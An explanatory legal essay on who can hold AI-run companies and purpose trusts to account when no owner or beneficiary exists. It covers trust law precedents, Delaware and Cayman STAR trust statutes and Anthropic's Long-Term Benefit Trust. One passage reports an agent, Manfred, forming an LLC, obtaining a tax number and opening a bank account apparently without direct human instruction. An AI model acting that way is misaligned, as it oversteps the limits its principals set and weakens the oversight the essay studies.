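# Who can hold an AI-run legal entity to account when no beneficiary exists

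## What goes missing when an entity has no beneficiary, member or owner?

A legal entity is an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human managers ordinarily make its decisions, and the people it exists to benefit can ordinarily challenge them in a meeting or in court. Some legal forms have no such people, and judges were arguing about these arrangements long before computers existed. Certain trusts exist to carry out a purpose, such as maintaining a monument, and certain foundations and companies have no shareholders or members.

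Software can now do the managers' work as well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. Agents already set prices, recruit staff and order stock for a few small businesses. A legal entity is AI-run if an AI system makes its decisions. It may still have an owner who can step in. If it has none, someone else must be able to find out what it is doing, challenge it and, if necessary, close it. Who that is depends on the entity's legal form.

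### A trust, a company and an LLC

Suppose Ruth gives her brother Tom $300,000 and instructs him in writing to spend it on her grandson Eli's schooling. Ruth has created a trust and is its settlor, the person who supplies the property and sets the terms. Tom is the trustee, who holds the money in his own name and manages it, and Eli is the beneficiary. Tom owes Eli a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else, so he may not spend the money on himself even though his name is on the account. In English and American law the trust is not a legal person, so outsiders deal with Tom.

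A company, by contrast, is a legal person. If four neighbours each pay $10,000 for shares in a bakery company, the company owns the ovens and owes the rent, while the neighbours own only their shares. They elect directors, who run the bakery and owe their fiduciary duties to the company. If the bakery fails, its landlord can claim the company's assets but ordinarily not the neighbours' savings, a protection known as the liability shield.

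A limited liability company (LLC) is an American business form with the same liability shield and looser internal rules. Its owners are called members. Two sisters who open a bicycle workshop as an LLC would sign an operating agreement, the contract that settles who manages the business, how they divide the profit and what happens when one of them leaves. They can run the workshop themselves or appoint an outside manager. State law fills the gaps in the agreement and overrides it on only a few points. The agreement can therefore oblige the manager to carry out whatever an AI system decides, which is why LLCs appeal to people who want to put software in charge.

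### Five powers

Eli, the neighbours and the sisters hold broadly similar powers over the people who manage their affairs.

| Power | Beneficiary of a trust | Shareholder of a company | Member of an LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Can ask the trustee for accounts | Can see accounts or records, on conditions that vary by jurisdiction | Can inspect records, within limits in the operating agreement |
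| Sue the managers | Sues the trustee for breach of trust | Usually sues on the company's behalf | Sues on the LLC's behalf, or for breach of the agreement |
| Remove them | Asks a court to replace the trustee | Votes the directors out | Votes, as the agreement provides |
| Recover property | Can follow trust property into the hands of people who took it as a gift or knew of the breach | Asks a court to order its return to the company | Asks a court to order its return to the LLC |
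| End the entity | Can sometimes demand the whole fund | Votes to wind the company up | Votes to dissolve, or asks a court to do so |

The power to end a trust varies most from place to place. Under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries can agree to end the trust and take the fund, whatever the settlor wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole fund. American courts generally refuse to allow this if it would defeat one of the settlor's important purposes.

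Information matters most in practice, because Eli cannot complain about spending he has never heard of. Removal is useful because the neighbours can vote out a careless director without proving that the carelessness cost them anything, as they would have to in a lawsuit for damages. When a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company, so the shareholder benefits only indirectly.

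These people also have a motive to use their powers. If Tom gambles away the fund, Eli loses his schooling, and Eli or his parents will probably notice. A legislature can give an appointed official the same five powers, but it is harder to give the official as strong a reason to watch the accounts.

### Two kinds of accountability

If Ruth had instead told Tom to spend the $300,000 on keeping her late husband's fishing boat on display in the harbour, Eli would have no claim to any of it. If Tom then let the boat rot and bought himself a car with the money, no beneficiary could take him to court. Nobody would hold any of the five powers unless the law gave them to someone else.

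However, a shipwright whom Tom has not paid can still sue him, as can a visitor injured by the falling mast, and the tax authority can still demand its tax. These outsiders enforce their own rights, or the public's, and don't need a beneficiary to do it for them. The entity has lost internal accountability, meaning the means of keeping managers to its own terms, but it still has external accountability to creditors, victims and the state.

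Neither can replace the other. If an entity pays its bills and obeys the law, an ordinary creditor has nothing to complain about, even if the managers abandoned the entity's purpose years ago. The bakery's shareholders may be content with directors who pour waste oil into the river.

External accountability can still weaken when the owner disappears. Owners with money at stake often notice problems before they affect anyone else. Courts sometimes set aside limited liability and make an owner pay, for instance when the owner has used the company for fraud, but they can't do this if there is no owner. Outsiders may also struggle to find a person to deal with. In *Responsibility Gap* (2026), the software firm Redwerk raises this problem from a buyer's point of view, asking "who do you serve when something breaks?" if a supplier turns out to be a company with no humans in it.

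A claimant can deliver a lawsuit to an American LLC through its formally designated agent. In the Ohio Revised Code, for example, *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires the document that creates an LLC to give the name and street address of a statutory agent, who receives legal papers for the company, together with the agent's signed acceptance. The lawsuit may go unread, but an entity that ignores it can lose by default, and the claimant can then pursue its assets.

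### The entity is the legal person, the AI is not

An AI system does not become a legal person by running a company. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because they can still do things that would be civil wrongs or crimes if a human did them. Kolt imagines a founder who leaves market research, product design and investor forecasts to unsupervised agents. One agent may breach a website's terms of use and another may mislead investors. The agents cannot be defendants, and Kolt points out that it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what autonomous agents did.

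A claimant is better placed if the founder runs the business through a company, because the company makes the contracts and is a defendant with a name, an address and perhaps some money. The company also cannot easily shift the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a fare reduction that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

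*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap". The technical standards that agents use to identify themselves to one another can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Incorporation narrows that gap for outsiders by giving them a legal person to sue. It does not narrow the gap inside the entity, because a company cannot be relied on to police its managers when those managers decide whether it sues.

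A trustee must be able to own property, and software cannot, so an AI system can run a trust only by directing a trustee that is a human or a company.

### Owner, watcher or neither

AI-run entities differ in who, if anyone, holds the five powers. In the simplest arrangement, a human owns the entity, directly or through another company, and the AI system manages it. The owner could interfere, even if they never do. A draft Delaware bill for "Artificial Intelligence Companies" follows this pattern. Each company would have one human or corporate member, who would have to keep it funded, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

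Other AI-run entities could have no owner but still have a human office-holder who watches the managers, such as the enforcer of a purpose trust or the supervisor of a foundation without members. An office-holder has only the powers that the statute and the founding documents confer, which may not include all five.

An AI-run entity could also have no owner and no one overseeing it. The example usually suggested is an LLC whose last member has left and which is supposed to continue under its operating agreement. No one inside the entity could then hold it to account, so accountability would depend entirely on outsiders.

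Two well-known experiments from 2026 show that a business's leases, employment contracts and registration forms are a better guide than publicity to which of these descriptions fits it.

### Andon Market: an owner who stands back

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, games and prints, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. The startup Andon Labs made Luna and wanted to see how an agent would behave when running a real business. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the company provided $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, and interviewed and hired the staff. It also muddled the staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need.

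Andon Market's website describes the shop as San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". The legal commitments, however, trace back to humans. Axel Backlund, who runs Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, told ABC News that they both signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Fortune (2026) reported that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. Luna had a corporate credit card and uploaded the business's articles of incorporation to job sites when it advertised for staff, according to Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents. A company therefore existed before Luna hired anyone.

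These facts are enough to place Andon Market among AI-run businesses with a human owner, though they don't establish who holds the shares in Andon Labs or whether the shop has a separate company of its own. Luna is "owner" only as a job title. As tenant and employer, Andon Labs can withdraw Luna's authority, replace it with another system or a person, and close the shop. An unpaid candle supplier would have an ordinary company to pursue.

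### ClawBank and Manfred: an owner nobody has named

The second experiment is harder to classify. ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reported that the announcement cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. Manfred also completed Form SS-4, the application for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to identify a business for tax, and received the number within seconds. According to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services firm BlockEden.xyz, Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account in the company's name, and no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) asserted, without giving a source, that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself".

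The legal rules make that very hard to believe. The Ohio filing created Aineko LLC; an EIN does not create a company or confer personhood. Ohio requires "one or more persons" to execute the articles, and an AI system is not a person. A human may have signed, or another company may have signed through a human officer. Even if Manfred typed a name into the form, the legal act had to be someone else's. Claw Times conceded that a human must co-sign the initial filing, which is hard to reconcile with its claim about ownership.

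The tax form raises the same difficulty. Every applicant must name a responsible party. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or controls the entity, or exercises effective control over it, and who manages its funds directly or indirectly. This party "must be a person, not an entity", and since May 2019 it has had to be an individual with a personal taxpayer number, as the law firm Krieg DeVault explains. The IRS also bars nominees, people who lend their names during the formation of a business but have little or no control over its assets. It follows, as BlockEden.xyz points out, that the application either named a human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or contained inaccurate information. An automated portal issues the number in seconds, so receiving one hardly shows that anyone investigated who controls the company.

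Banks, too, must identify the people behind a business account. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes a comparable service, Meow, where an agent can do nearly all the work of opening an account, but the human owner must enter a Social Security number, photograph a driving licence and take a selfie. The order of events at ClawBank is also unclear. JBizNews reported that Manfred had claimed to have a bank account before it registered the Ohio company. If so, that account must at first have belonged to another customer.

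In a statement quoted by BlockEden.xyz, ClawBank says the company operates within existing American frameworks, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required". It does not claim that nobody owns the company. Yet neither BlockEden.xyz, Claw Times nor JBizNews names a human member of Aineko LLC or the person who signed for it. American law allows such an owner to remain publicly unnamed. Ohio does not require the articles to include the members' names. BlockEden.xyz also raised the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law on disclosing companies' real owners, but companies created in the United States are now exempt from that reporting, as Compliance Alliance's *LLC Cheat Sheet* (2026) records. The IRS and the bank may well have a name on file that a creditor could learn only through a lawsuit.

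Aineko LLC is therefore most probably an AI-run company with a human owner, like Andon Market, except that its owner is hidden. This is uncertain because the IRS asks for a person in control, who need not be a member. A human who controlled the bank account but owned nothing would satisfy the tax rule. The IRS could contact that person, but the tax form alone would not oblige them to hold Manfred to the operating agreement.

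A third experiment approached ownership through a trust. In This Week in Startups' *Can an AI Agent Legally Own a Company?* (2026), a podcast episode released on the day of ClawBank's announcement, the guest Christian van der Henst discussed Valerie, an agent that runs a vending machine in San Francisco, and the idea of giving an agent ownership of a business this way. Valerie cannot be a beneficiary in the ordinary sense, because software cannot own property or sue a trustee. Without a human beneficiary, such a trust would be a trust for a purpose, and nobody would be in Eli's position to enforce it.

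## Why do courts refuse trusts that nobody can enforce, and what exceptions exist?

An English court would probably hold Ruth's trust for the fishing boat void, because a trust for a purpose is ordinarily void unless the purpose is charitable. Tom would then have to return the $300,000 to Ruth or her estate. Under the beneficiary principle, a valid trust needs identifiable people who can ask a court to enforce it. Judges have allowed a few exceptions, and most American states have gone further by passing statutes that let the person creating a trust appoint someone to enforce it.

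### The bishop, the newspaper and the memorial

Lawyers usually trace the principle to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804–05). Ann Cracherode left the residue of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives, who would inherit if the gift failed, challenged it. The bishop did not claim the money for himself, so the court had to decide whether he held it on a valid trust.

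In Morice v Bishop of Durham, Ann Cracherode had left property to the bishop in trust for "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choosing. Sir William Grant, the first judge to hear the case, held that the trust failed and the property went to her relatives. A court enforces a trust only when someone with a right to complain asks it to. If nobody has that right, the trustee can do as he likes with the property. Grant reasoned that this would make the bishop its owner, which Cracherode had not intended. "There must be somebody," he wrote, "in whose favour the court can decree performance." The attorney general enforces charitable trusts, but he could not enforce this one because "liberality" includes generous acts that are not charitable. Lord Eldon agreed on appeal. He added that a court must be able to review what a trustee has done and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies,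 and it can do neither without knowing what the trust requires.

In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), Viscount Astor had put nearly all the shares in the company that owned *The Observer* into a trust for purposes that included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were too vague for a court to supervise. He was also uneasy about large private funds "which no court and no department of state can control". In *Re Endacott* (1960), the Court of Appeal struck down a gift to a Devon parish council to provide "some useful memorial to myself".

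### What an enforcer would cure

These judges had more than one objection, and appointing an enforcer does not answer all of them. Suppose Ruth's document names her neighbour Grace as enforcer and gives her the right to sue Tom.

As enforcer, Grace can take Tom to court. The trusts scholar David Hayton has argued that this should be enough even without a statute, since Grant asked only for "somebody" and an enforcer meets that requirement. The counterargument is that Grace loses nothing if Tom lets the boat rot. If the two of them quietly divided the money, nobody else would have a right to object, so together they would have something close to the ownership that Grant refused to give the bishop. English courts have not settled the point.

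Grace cannot help if the purpose is too vague. If Ruth had told Tom to buy "something useful for the harbour", and he chose a bench when Grace wanted a lamp, a judge would have no standard for deciding between them. More precise drafting solves this, whether or not the trust has an enforcer. A judge can check whether Tom has followed an instruction to keep the boat afloat and open to visitors on Saturdays.

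Appointing an enforcer also does not answer the objection that a purpose trust can tie up property indefinitely, and a diligent enforcer would only make such a trust last longer. Adult beneficiaries can often agree to end their trust under *Saunders v Vautier*, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to agree. Money held in trust for a boat would have to stay there even if the harbour silted up and nobody came to look. English judges therefore set a time limit of 21 years, or of a life plus 21 years if the document measures the period by the life of someone already living. In *Musset v Bingle* (1876), the court allowed £300 for building a monument but refused £200 for its upkeep, which could have gone on for ever. Viscount Astor's lawyers had kept his settlement within the time limit, but it failed on the other two grounds.

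### Charities

No individual owns the fund in a charitable trust either, yet charitable trusts are valid throughout the common-law world. The attorney general can sue the trustees on the public's behalf. Over centuries, courts have settled which purposes count as charitable, including relieving poverty and advancing education or religion, and they can fill in the details if the donor's wording is loose. Charitable trusts may also last forever, because the public benefits from them and a court can redirect the fund if the original purpose becomes impossible.

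Under the common-law rule, a donor who has completed a charitable gift cannot sue over its use unless the donor expressly reserved that right. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* reproduces a decision that takes this rule from the Connecticut case *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v University of Bridgeport* (1997).

An AI-run entity could have a charitable purpose, such as providing free tutoring, and the attorney general would then supervise it. A trust to keep a vending-machine business going would not count as charitable, even if the business served its customers well.

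### Horses, hounds and graves

Courts also tolerate a few trusts that are neither charitable nor for people, mostly for the care of a testator's animals, grave or monument. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a testator left £50 a year for the care of his black mare, and the executor could keep whatever the mare did not need. The judge upheld the gift because the people entitled to the rest of the estate could return to court if the executor neglected the mare.

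*Re Thompson* (1934) followed the same method. A testator left £1,000 to a friend for the promotion of fox-hunting and the residue of his estate to Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college. The judge made the friend promise the court that he would spend the money on fox-hunting, and allowed the college to return to court if he did not.

This arrangement gives someone a limited financial reason to watch the trustee. Trinity Hall stood to gain from catching the friend misusing the money, but it had no stake in whether fox-hunting flourished and would have gained more if the purpose had failed altogether. A settlor can still use the method well. Ruth, for example, could provide that if Tom stops maintaining the boat, whatever is left goes to a lifeboat charity, which would give the charity a motive to inspect the boat.

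*Re Dean* (1889) is harder to explain. The testator left £750 a year for up to fifty years to maintain his horses and hounds. Mr Justice North rejected the argument that every trust needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, noting that courts already upheld trusts for monuments. He did not explain how a period of fifty years, not tied to anyone's lifetime, could satisfy the time limit. Later judges have left these precedents in place without extending them. In *Re Endacott*, Lord Justice Harman called them "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant" and declined to add to them. An English court is therefore very unlikely to accept an analogy between a trust to keep an AI agent running and a trust to maintain a horse.

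### People who benefit in fact

*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) opened a wider exception. A company had provided land for trustees to maintain as a sports ground, mainly for its employees. The employees did not own the land and could not demand a share of its value, so in form the trust was for a purpose. Mr Justice Goff upheld it. In his view, the beneficiary principle exists to defeat trusts for abstract or impersonal purposes, where no one is in a position to sue. Here the employees used the ground and the court could identify them, so they could ask it to stop the trustees from using the land for something else or to order them to let employees in. The deed also kept within the time limit.

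The group that benefits must be a manageable size. In 1986 West Yorkshire County Council tried to set up a trust for any or all of the county's inhabitants. The court held it void, partly because about two and a half million people were too many for a trust to work. A trust to run a scheduling tool for the members of one housing co-operative could probably rely on *Denley*, even if software managed the tool, but a trust to run the same tool for everyone on the internet could not.

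### The American statutes

The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute that more than thirty American states have adopted in some form. Section 408 covers trusts for animals, and section 409 covers trusts for other non-charitable purposes. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a separate rule in title 12, section 3556 of its code.

| | Code section 408 | Code section 409 | Delaware section 3556 |
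|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Care of an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime | Any other valid purpose, including one the trustee selects | Any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment" |
| Who may enforce | A person the trust document names or, failing that, one the court appoints | The same | The same; the statute calls this person an enforcer |
| Who may ask the court to appoint or remove that person | Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare | No express rule | Anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond the general public's, unless the document provides otherwise |
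| Time limit | Death of the last animal | 21 years | None |
| Property the purpose does not need | Returns to the settlor or the settlor's successors if a court finds the fund too large | The same | Stays in the trust until it ends |

Section 409 gives an enforcer standing, which English courts have hesitated to do. It also allows much vaguer purposes. Pennsylvania's version, set out in Counsel Stack's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, allows a trust for a purpose "to be selected by the trustee". Ann Cracherode's gift to the bishop would have been valid under that wording, though only for 21 years. To deal with tied-up property, the drafters kept a time limit and added a rule about surplus.

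In 2008, a New York judge applied a state rule similar to the surplus rule and cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million. The surplus rule also gives the settlor's heirs a reason to watch the trustees, as Trinity Hall had, because the heirs usually receive what the court releases.

Section 409 suits a business poorly because a profitable shop will eventually hold more than its purpose needs, and the founder's heirs could then ask a court for the excess. After 21 years, nobody could enforce the trust. Oregon passed a separate statute in 2019 for trusts with a business purpose. Delaware applies neither limit. Its section 3556 sets no deadline, and in 1995 the state abolished its rule against perpetual trusts for personal property, which includes company shares.

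### How much a Delaware settlor can switch off

Delaware rewrote section 3556 in August 2025. The earlier text, reproduced in Justia's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), already allowed a person named in the document, or one appointed by the court, to enforce the trust. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* called that person an enforcer and set out the enforcer's powers. Plural Policy's *HB 103* (2025) shows that no legislator in either chamber voted against the bill. The official summary there describes the changes as bringing Delaware into line with modern purpose-trust statutes elsewhere. The act covers trusts "whenever created", including those that predate it.

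The new default rules are fairly protective. The current text on Counsel Stack makes an enforcer a fiduciary, and anyone who accepts the office also accepts the authority of Delaware's courts. People with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court for trust and company disputes, to remove an enforcer. But receiving money from the trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so a harbour museum that Tom paid to look after the boat would not gain Eli's rights.

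A settlor can change nearly all of this. The trust document can free the enforcer from fiduciary duty, take away other people's right to seek the enforcer's removal, and give the enforcer or some other person "exclusive standing" to enforce the trust. If it does all three, the trustees could answer to one person, who would owe the purpose no loyalty and whom nobody else could ask the court to replace. Nothing in section 3556 requires that person to be human, so a company could hold the office.

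Enforcers also have a say in changes to the trust. If it has no identifiable beneficiary, an enforcer in office must take part in any out-of-court settlement about it. While the settlor is alive, the parties can also change the trust by consent, provided each enforcer agrees or at least does not object. These too are default rules. If no enforcer is in office, the other parties can change the trust without anyone representing its purpose.

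The Court of Chancery can still modify or end a purpose trust whose purpose has failed. Under the provision in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), the court must direct the property in a way that fits the settlor's purposes, but a contrary term in the trust document overrides this too.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The best-known current trust of this kind is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds power over Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside a stated public benefit, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The trust exists to help keep the company to that balance. Humans run both the trust and the company, but the arrangement illustrates how lawyers draft enforcement rights when a trust has a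 purpose instead of beneficiaries.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. The filing states that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. The trust holds one such share, with no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four of its five trustee seats were filled at the time, by the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The filing expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily operations (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's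 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes who can hold those trustees to account. The trust agreement relies on Delaware's purpose-trust statute and gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments.

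Neither enforcer is well placed to represent humanity's interests. The company's board would ordinarily decide whether to sue the trustees, and the trustees choose most of the board. The stockholders are more independent, but they have the most reason to complain when the trustees' choices cost them money, and they might be content if the trustees neglected safety and the share price rose. A member of the public worried about safety could not easily sue, because section 3556 does not by default allow a case by someone with only "a general public interest". *Denley* would not help either, because the inhabitants of West Yorkshire were too large a group to qualify, and humanity is far larger.

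An empty board seat at Anthropic illustrates this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October 2026, shortly before the filing, describes the board's make-up. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive generally able to break a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, but if they did not, only the company or a qualifying group of stockholders had a clear right to press them. According to the same post, the trust agreement was not public at that date, so an outsider could not check what it required of the trustees.

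The right to amend a trust matters as much as the right to enforce it, because people who can rewrite a trust don't need to sue over it. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) recorded an amendment threshold of 85% of the voting power. The site relies on an AI model to check its entries, so this figure is less reliable than Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic then amended its certificate of incorporation in September, and loops found no clause in the new version that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other classes, and loops inferred that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

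The October filing describes a further change, due to take effect around the time of the share sale. An LLC belonging to the seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and other employees would receive Class E shares with votes on a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the executives the trust is supposed to check could overrule it with the support of their own staff.

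One argument for a power to change the trust is that a settlor who wants no time limit needs some way to correct a trust that has gone wrong. Anthropic's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Whether the power is safe depends on who holds it, because an independent court would have less to gain from weakening the trust than the company's executives do.

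A founder who copied these terms for an AI-run company would get much less from them. In practice, the AI system would decide whether the company sued its trustees, and if the trust were the only stockholder, there would be no independent investors to act in the company's place. The founder would have to name an outside enforcer.

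## How does the enforcer of a Cayman STAR trust work, and who watches the enforcer?

In 1997 the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, created a type of trust that depends entirely on its enforcer. It is called a STAR trust, after the law's title, Special Trusts (Alternative Regime). The rules are now in Part VIII of the Trusts Act, cited here under its former name as the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020).

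A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both. Any purpose is allowed if it is lawful and not contrary to public policy. A settlor opts in by declaring in the trust document that Part VIII applies. The trust can then last for ever, so Ruth could provide for the fishing boat without the 21-year limit that troubled English judges. *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025), by the offshore law firm Collas Crill, explains that the form often appeals to settlors who want to limit what their relatives can find out, and lists cryptocurrency holdings and commercial transactions among the common uses.

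### Only the enforcer can sue

Under section 100, beneficiaries of a STAR trust cannot enforce it merely because they are beneficiaries. They have no enforceable right against the trustee or the enforcer, or to the trust property. If Ruth had put Eli's school money into a STAR trust with Grace as enforcer, Tom could still pay Eli's fees, but if Tom bought himself a car with the trust's money, only Grace could take him to court. If Ruth appointed a beneficiary as enforcer, that person could sue, but only as enforcer. Beneficiaries also cannot use the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* to end the trust by agreement.

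A trust for a boat is much less odd under STAR, because it works in the same way as a STAR trust with beneficiaries, which does not rely on them for enforcement either.

The trust document can name the enforcer or give someone the power to choose one, and in some circumstances the court can appoint one. According to Ogier's *The role of enforcer* (2023), the enforcer can live anywhere and can be an individual, several people acting jointly or a company. Software is none of these, but a company that relies on software could be the enforcer.

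Section 102 gives the enforcer the rights of a beneficiary of an ordinary trust. Grace could learn the terms of the trust, obtain information from Tom, and inspect and copy the trust documents. She could ask the court to replace him, sue him for a breach, and recover trust property from third parties on the trust's behalf. But she could not demand the fund for herself, and all her rights are subject to the terms of her appointment, which Ruth writes.

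There is one exception to the enforcer's monopoly. A co-trustee can enforce another trustee's duties, and a new trustee can sue a predecessor.

### Who watches the enforcer

A settlor can give an enforcer either a right or a duty to enforce the trust. An enforcer with only a right may choose not to act on a breach. Unless there is evidence that the settlor intended otherwise, the law also presumes that every enforcer has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly with a view to the trust's proper execution.

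The settlor's freedom is limited by a rule that at least one capable enforcer must either be a beneficiary or have a duty to enforce the trust and be fit and willing to do it. If there is no such person, the trustee must go to court within thirty days and ask it to appoint a new enforcer, direct the running of the trust, or make some other order. A trustee who knowingly fails to apply commits an offence and faces a fine of 10,000 Cayman dollars. Delaware's statute has no equivalent.

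A trustee, another enforcer, or anyone the trust document expressly authorises can sue an enforcer who neglects a duty. This solves the problem of who enforces against the enforcer only if the settlor appoints additional trustees or enforcers, or authorises someone else to sue, although Ogier considers the problem "solved". In a trust with one trustee, one enforcer and no one else named, the two can sue only each other. The statute also allows only a trustee or an enforcer to ask the court to appoint a new enforcer, so a worried outsider cannot.

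### The licensed trustee

The trustee must be, or include, a trust company licensed in the Cayman Islands, unless the court allows otherwise. If Ruth wanted Tom as trustee, he would normally have to serve alongside such a company. The trustee must keep a record at the company's Cayman office of the trust's terms, the identities of the settlors, trustees and enforcers, the property held at the end of each accounting year, and every payment. Anyone who knowingly runs a STAR trust without a trust company risks up to five years in prison, as does a trustee who accepts property without taking steps to ensure that the settlor understands who will be able to enforce the trust.

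Theft is hard to charge when the stolen property has no other owner. Section 106 addresses this by treating trust property, for the purposes of criminal law, as belonging to someone other than the trustee and the enforcer, except for any share that the trust itself gives them. This partly answers Grant's objection in *Morice*. If Tom and Grace divided the boat fund between them, they would be committing theft, even if no private person could sue them.

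### When the purpose is unclear or out of date

A STAR trust can be valid even if its wording is vague. The trust document can give someone the power to settle what the wording means. If that fails, the court can rewrite the trust or draw up a plan for running it. The court may declare the trust void for uncertainty only if it cannot work out the settlor's general intention. Ann Cracherode's gift for "benevolence and liberality" might well have been valid under this rule.

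A purpose can also become impossible, unlawful or obsolete. Unless the trust document provides its own way of changing the purpose, the trustee must then ask the court to reform the trust *cy-près*, meaning "as near as possible" to what the settlor intended. If the court cannot find a substitute consistent with the settlor's general intention, the trustee must dispose of the property as though the trust had failed. In Ruth's case, if the boat became unseaworthy, a judge might allow a museum display. The court can act only if the trustee applies, and a trustee who earns an annual fee from a pointless trust has little incentive to do so.

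### The G Trust: can beneficiaries be heard?

The best evidence of how these rules work in practice is a family dispute described in Collas Crill's *STAR enforcer* (2025). Two brothers ran a business whose shares were in a Hong Kong trust. After one brother died suddenly, the other arranged to move the shares to a Cayman STAR trust, the G Trust. The widow, a beneficiary of both trusts, challenged the transfer in Hong Kong.

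The G Trust's trustee then discovered that words such as "spouses" and "children" might cover different people in the two trusts. The trustee and the settlor gave evidence that they had meant the beneficiaries to be the same. The trustee wanted the Cayman court to interpret the document that added beneficiaries and, if necessary, rectify it by correcting the wording to match what the signatories intended. Before spending trust money on this, the trustee asked for the court's approval, known as Beddoe relief.

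In *In the Matter of the G Trust* (2023), Mr Justice Kawaley of the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands assumed that the judge hearing the rectification case would want someone to argue against the change. He provisionally suggested the widow and her two daughters, with the trust paying their costs. Their lawyer estimated the cost of the case at $500,000, which Kawaley thought more realistic than the $30,000 minimum that the trustee's lawyer suggested.

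In *In the Matter of the G Trust* (2024), heard in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, the other parties objected that the statute assigns this role to the enforcer. The widow's side replied that the enforcer had already indicated support for the trustee and was not a party to the Hong Kong case. The judge, Kawaley, withdrew his suggestion. He held that Cayman law does not automatically require an opponent in a rectification case, and that there was "no proper basis for assuming" that beneficiaries were suitable opponents just because they were beneficiaries. He left the rectification judge to decide whether anyone should oppose the application, who should do so and who should pay.

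Everyone accepted that the beneficiaries could still take part in the rectification hearing, although Kawaley agreed that a beneficiary's voice is "far more muted" in a STAR trust than in an ordinary one. He did not appoint the enforcer as opponent. Cayman Finance's *STARs align* (2026), written by a lawyer who acted for the trustee, infers from the ruling that the enforcer might be the better choice for that role.

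If the trust had had no beneficiaries, there would have been no widow to point out that the enforcer had sided with the trustee. When the enforcer and trustee of a purpose trust agree, the court may hear only one side unless the judge looks for someone to argue the other.

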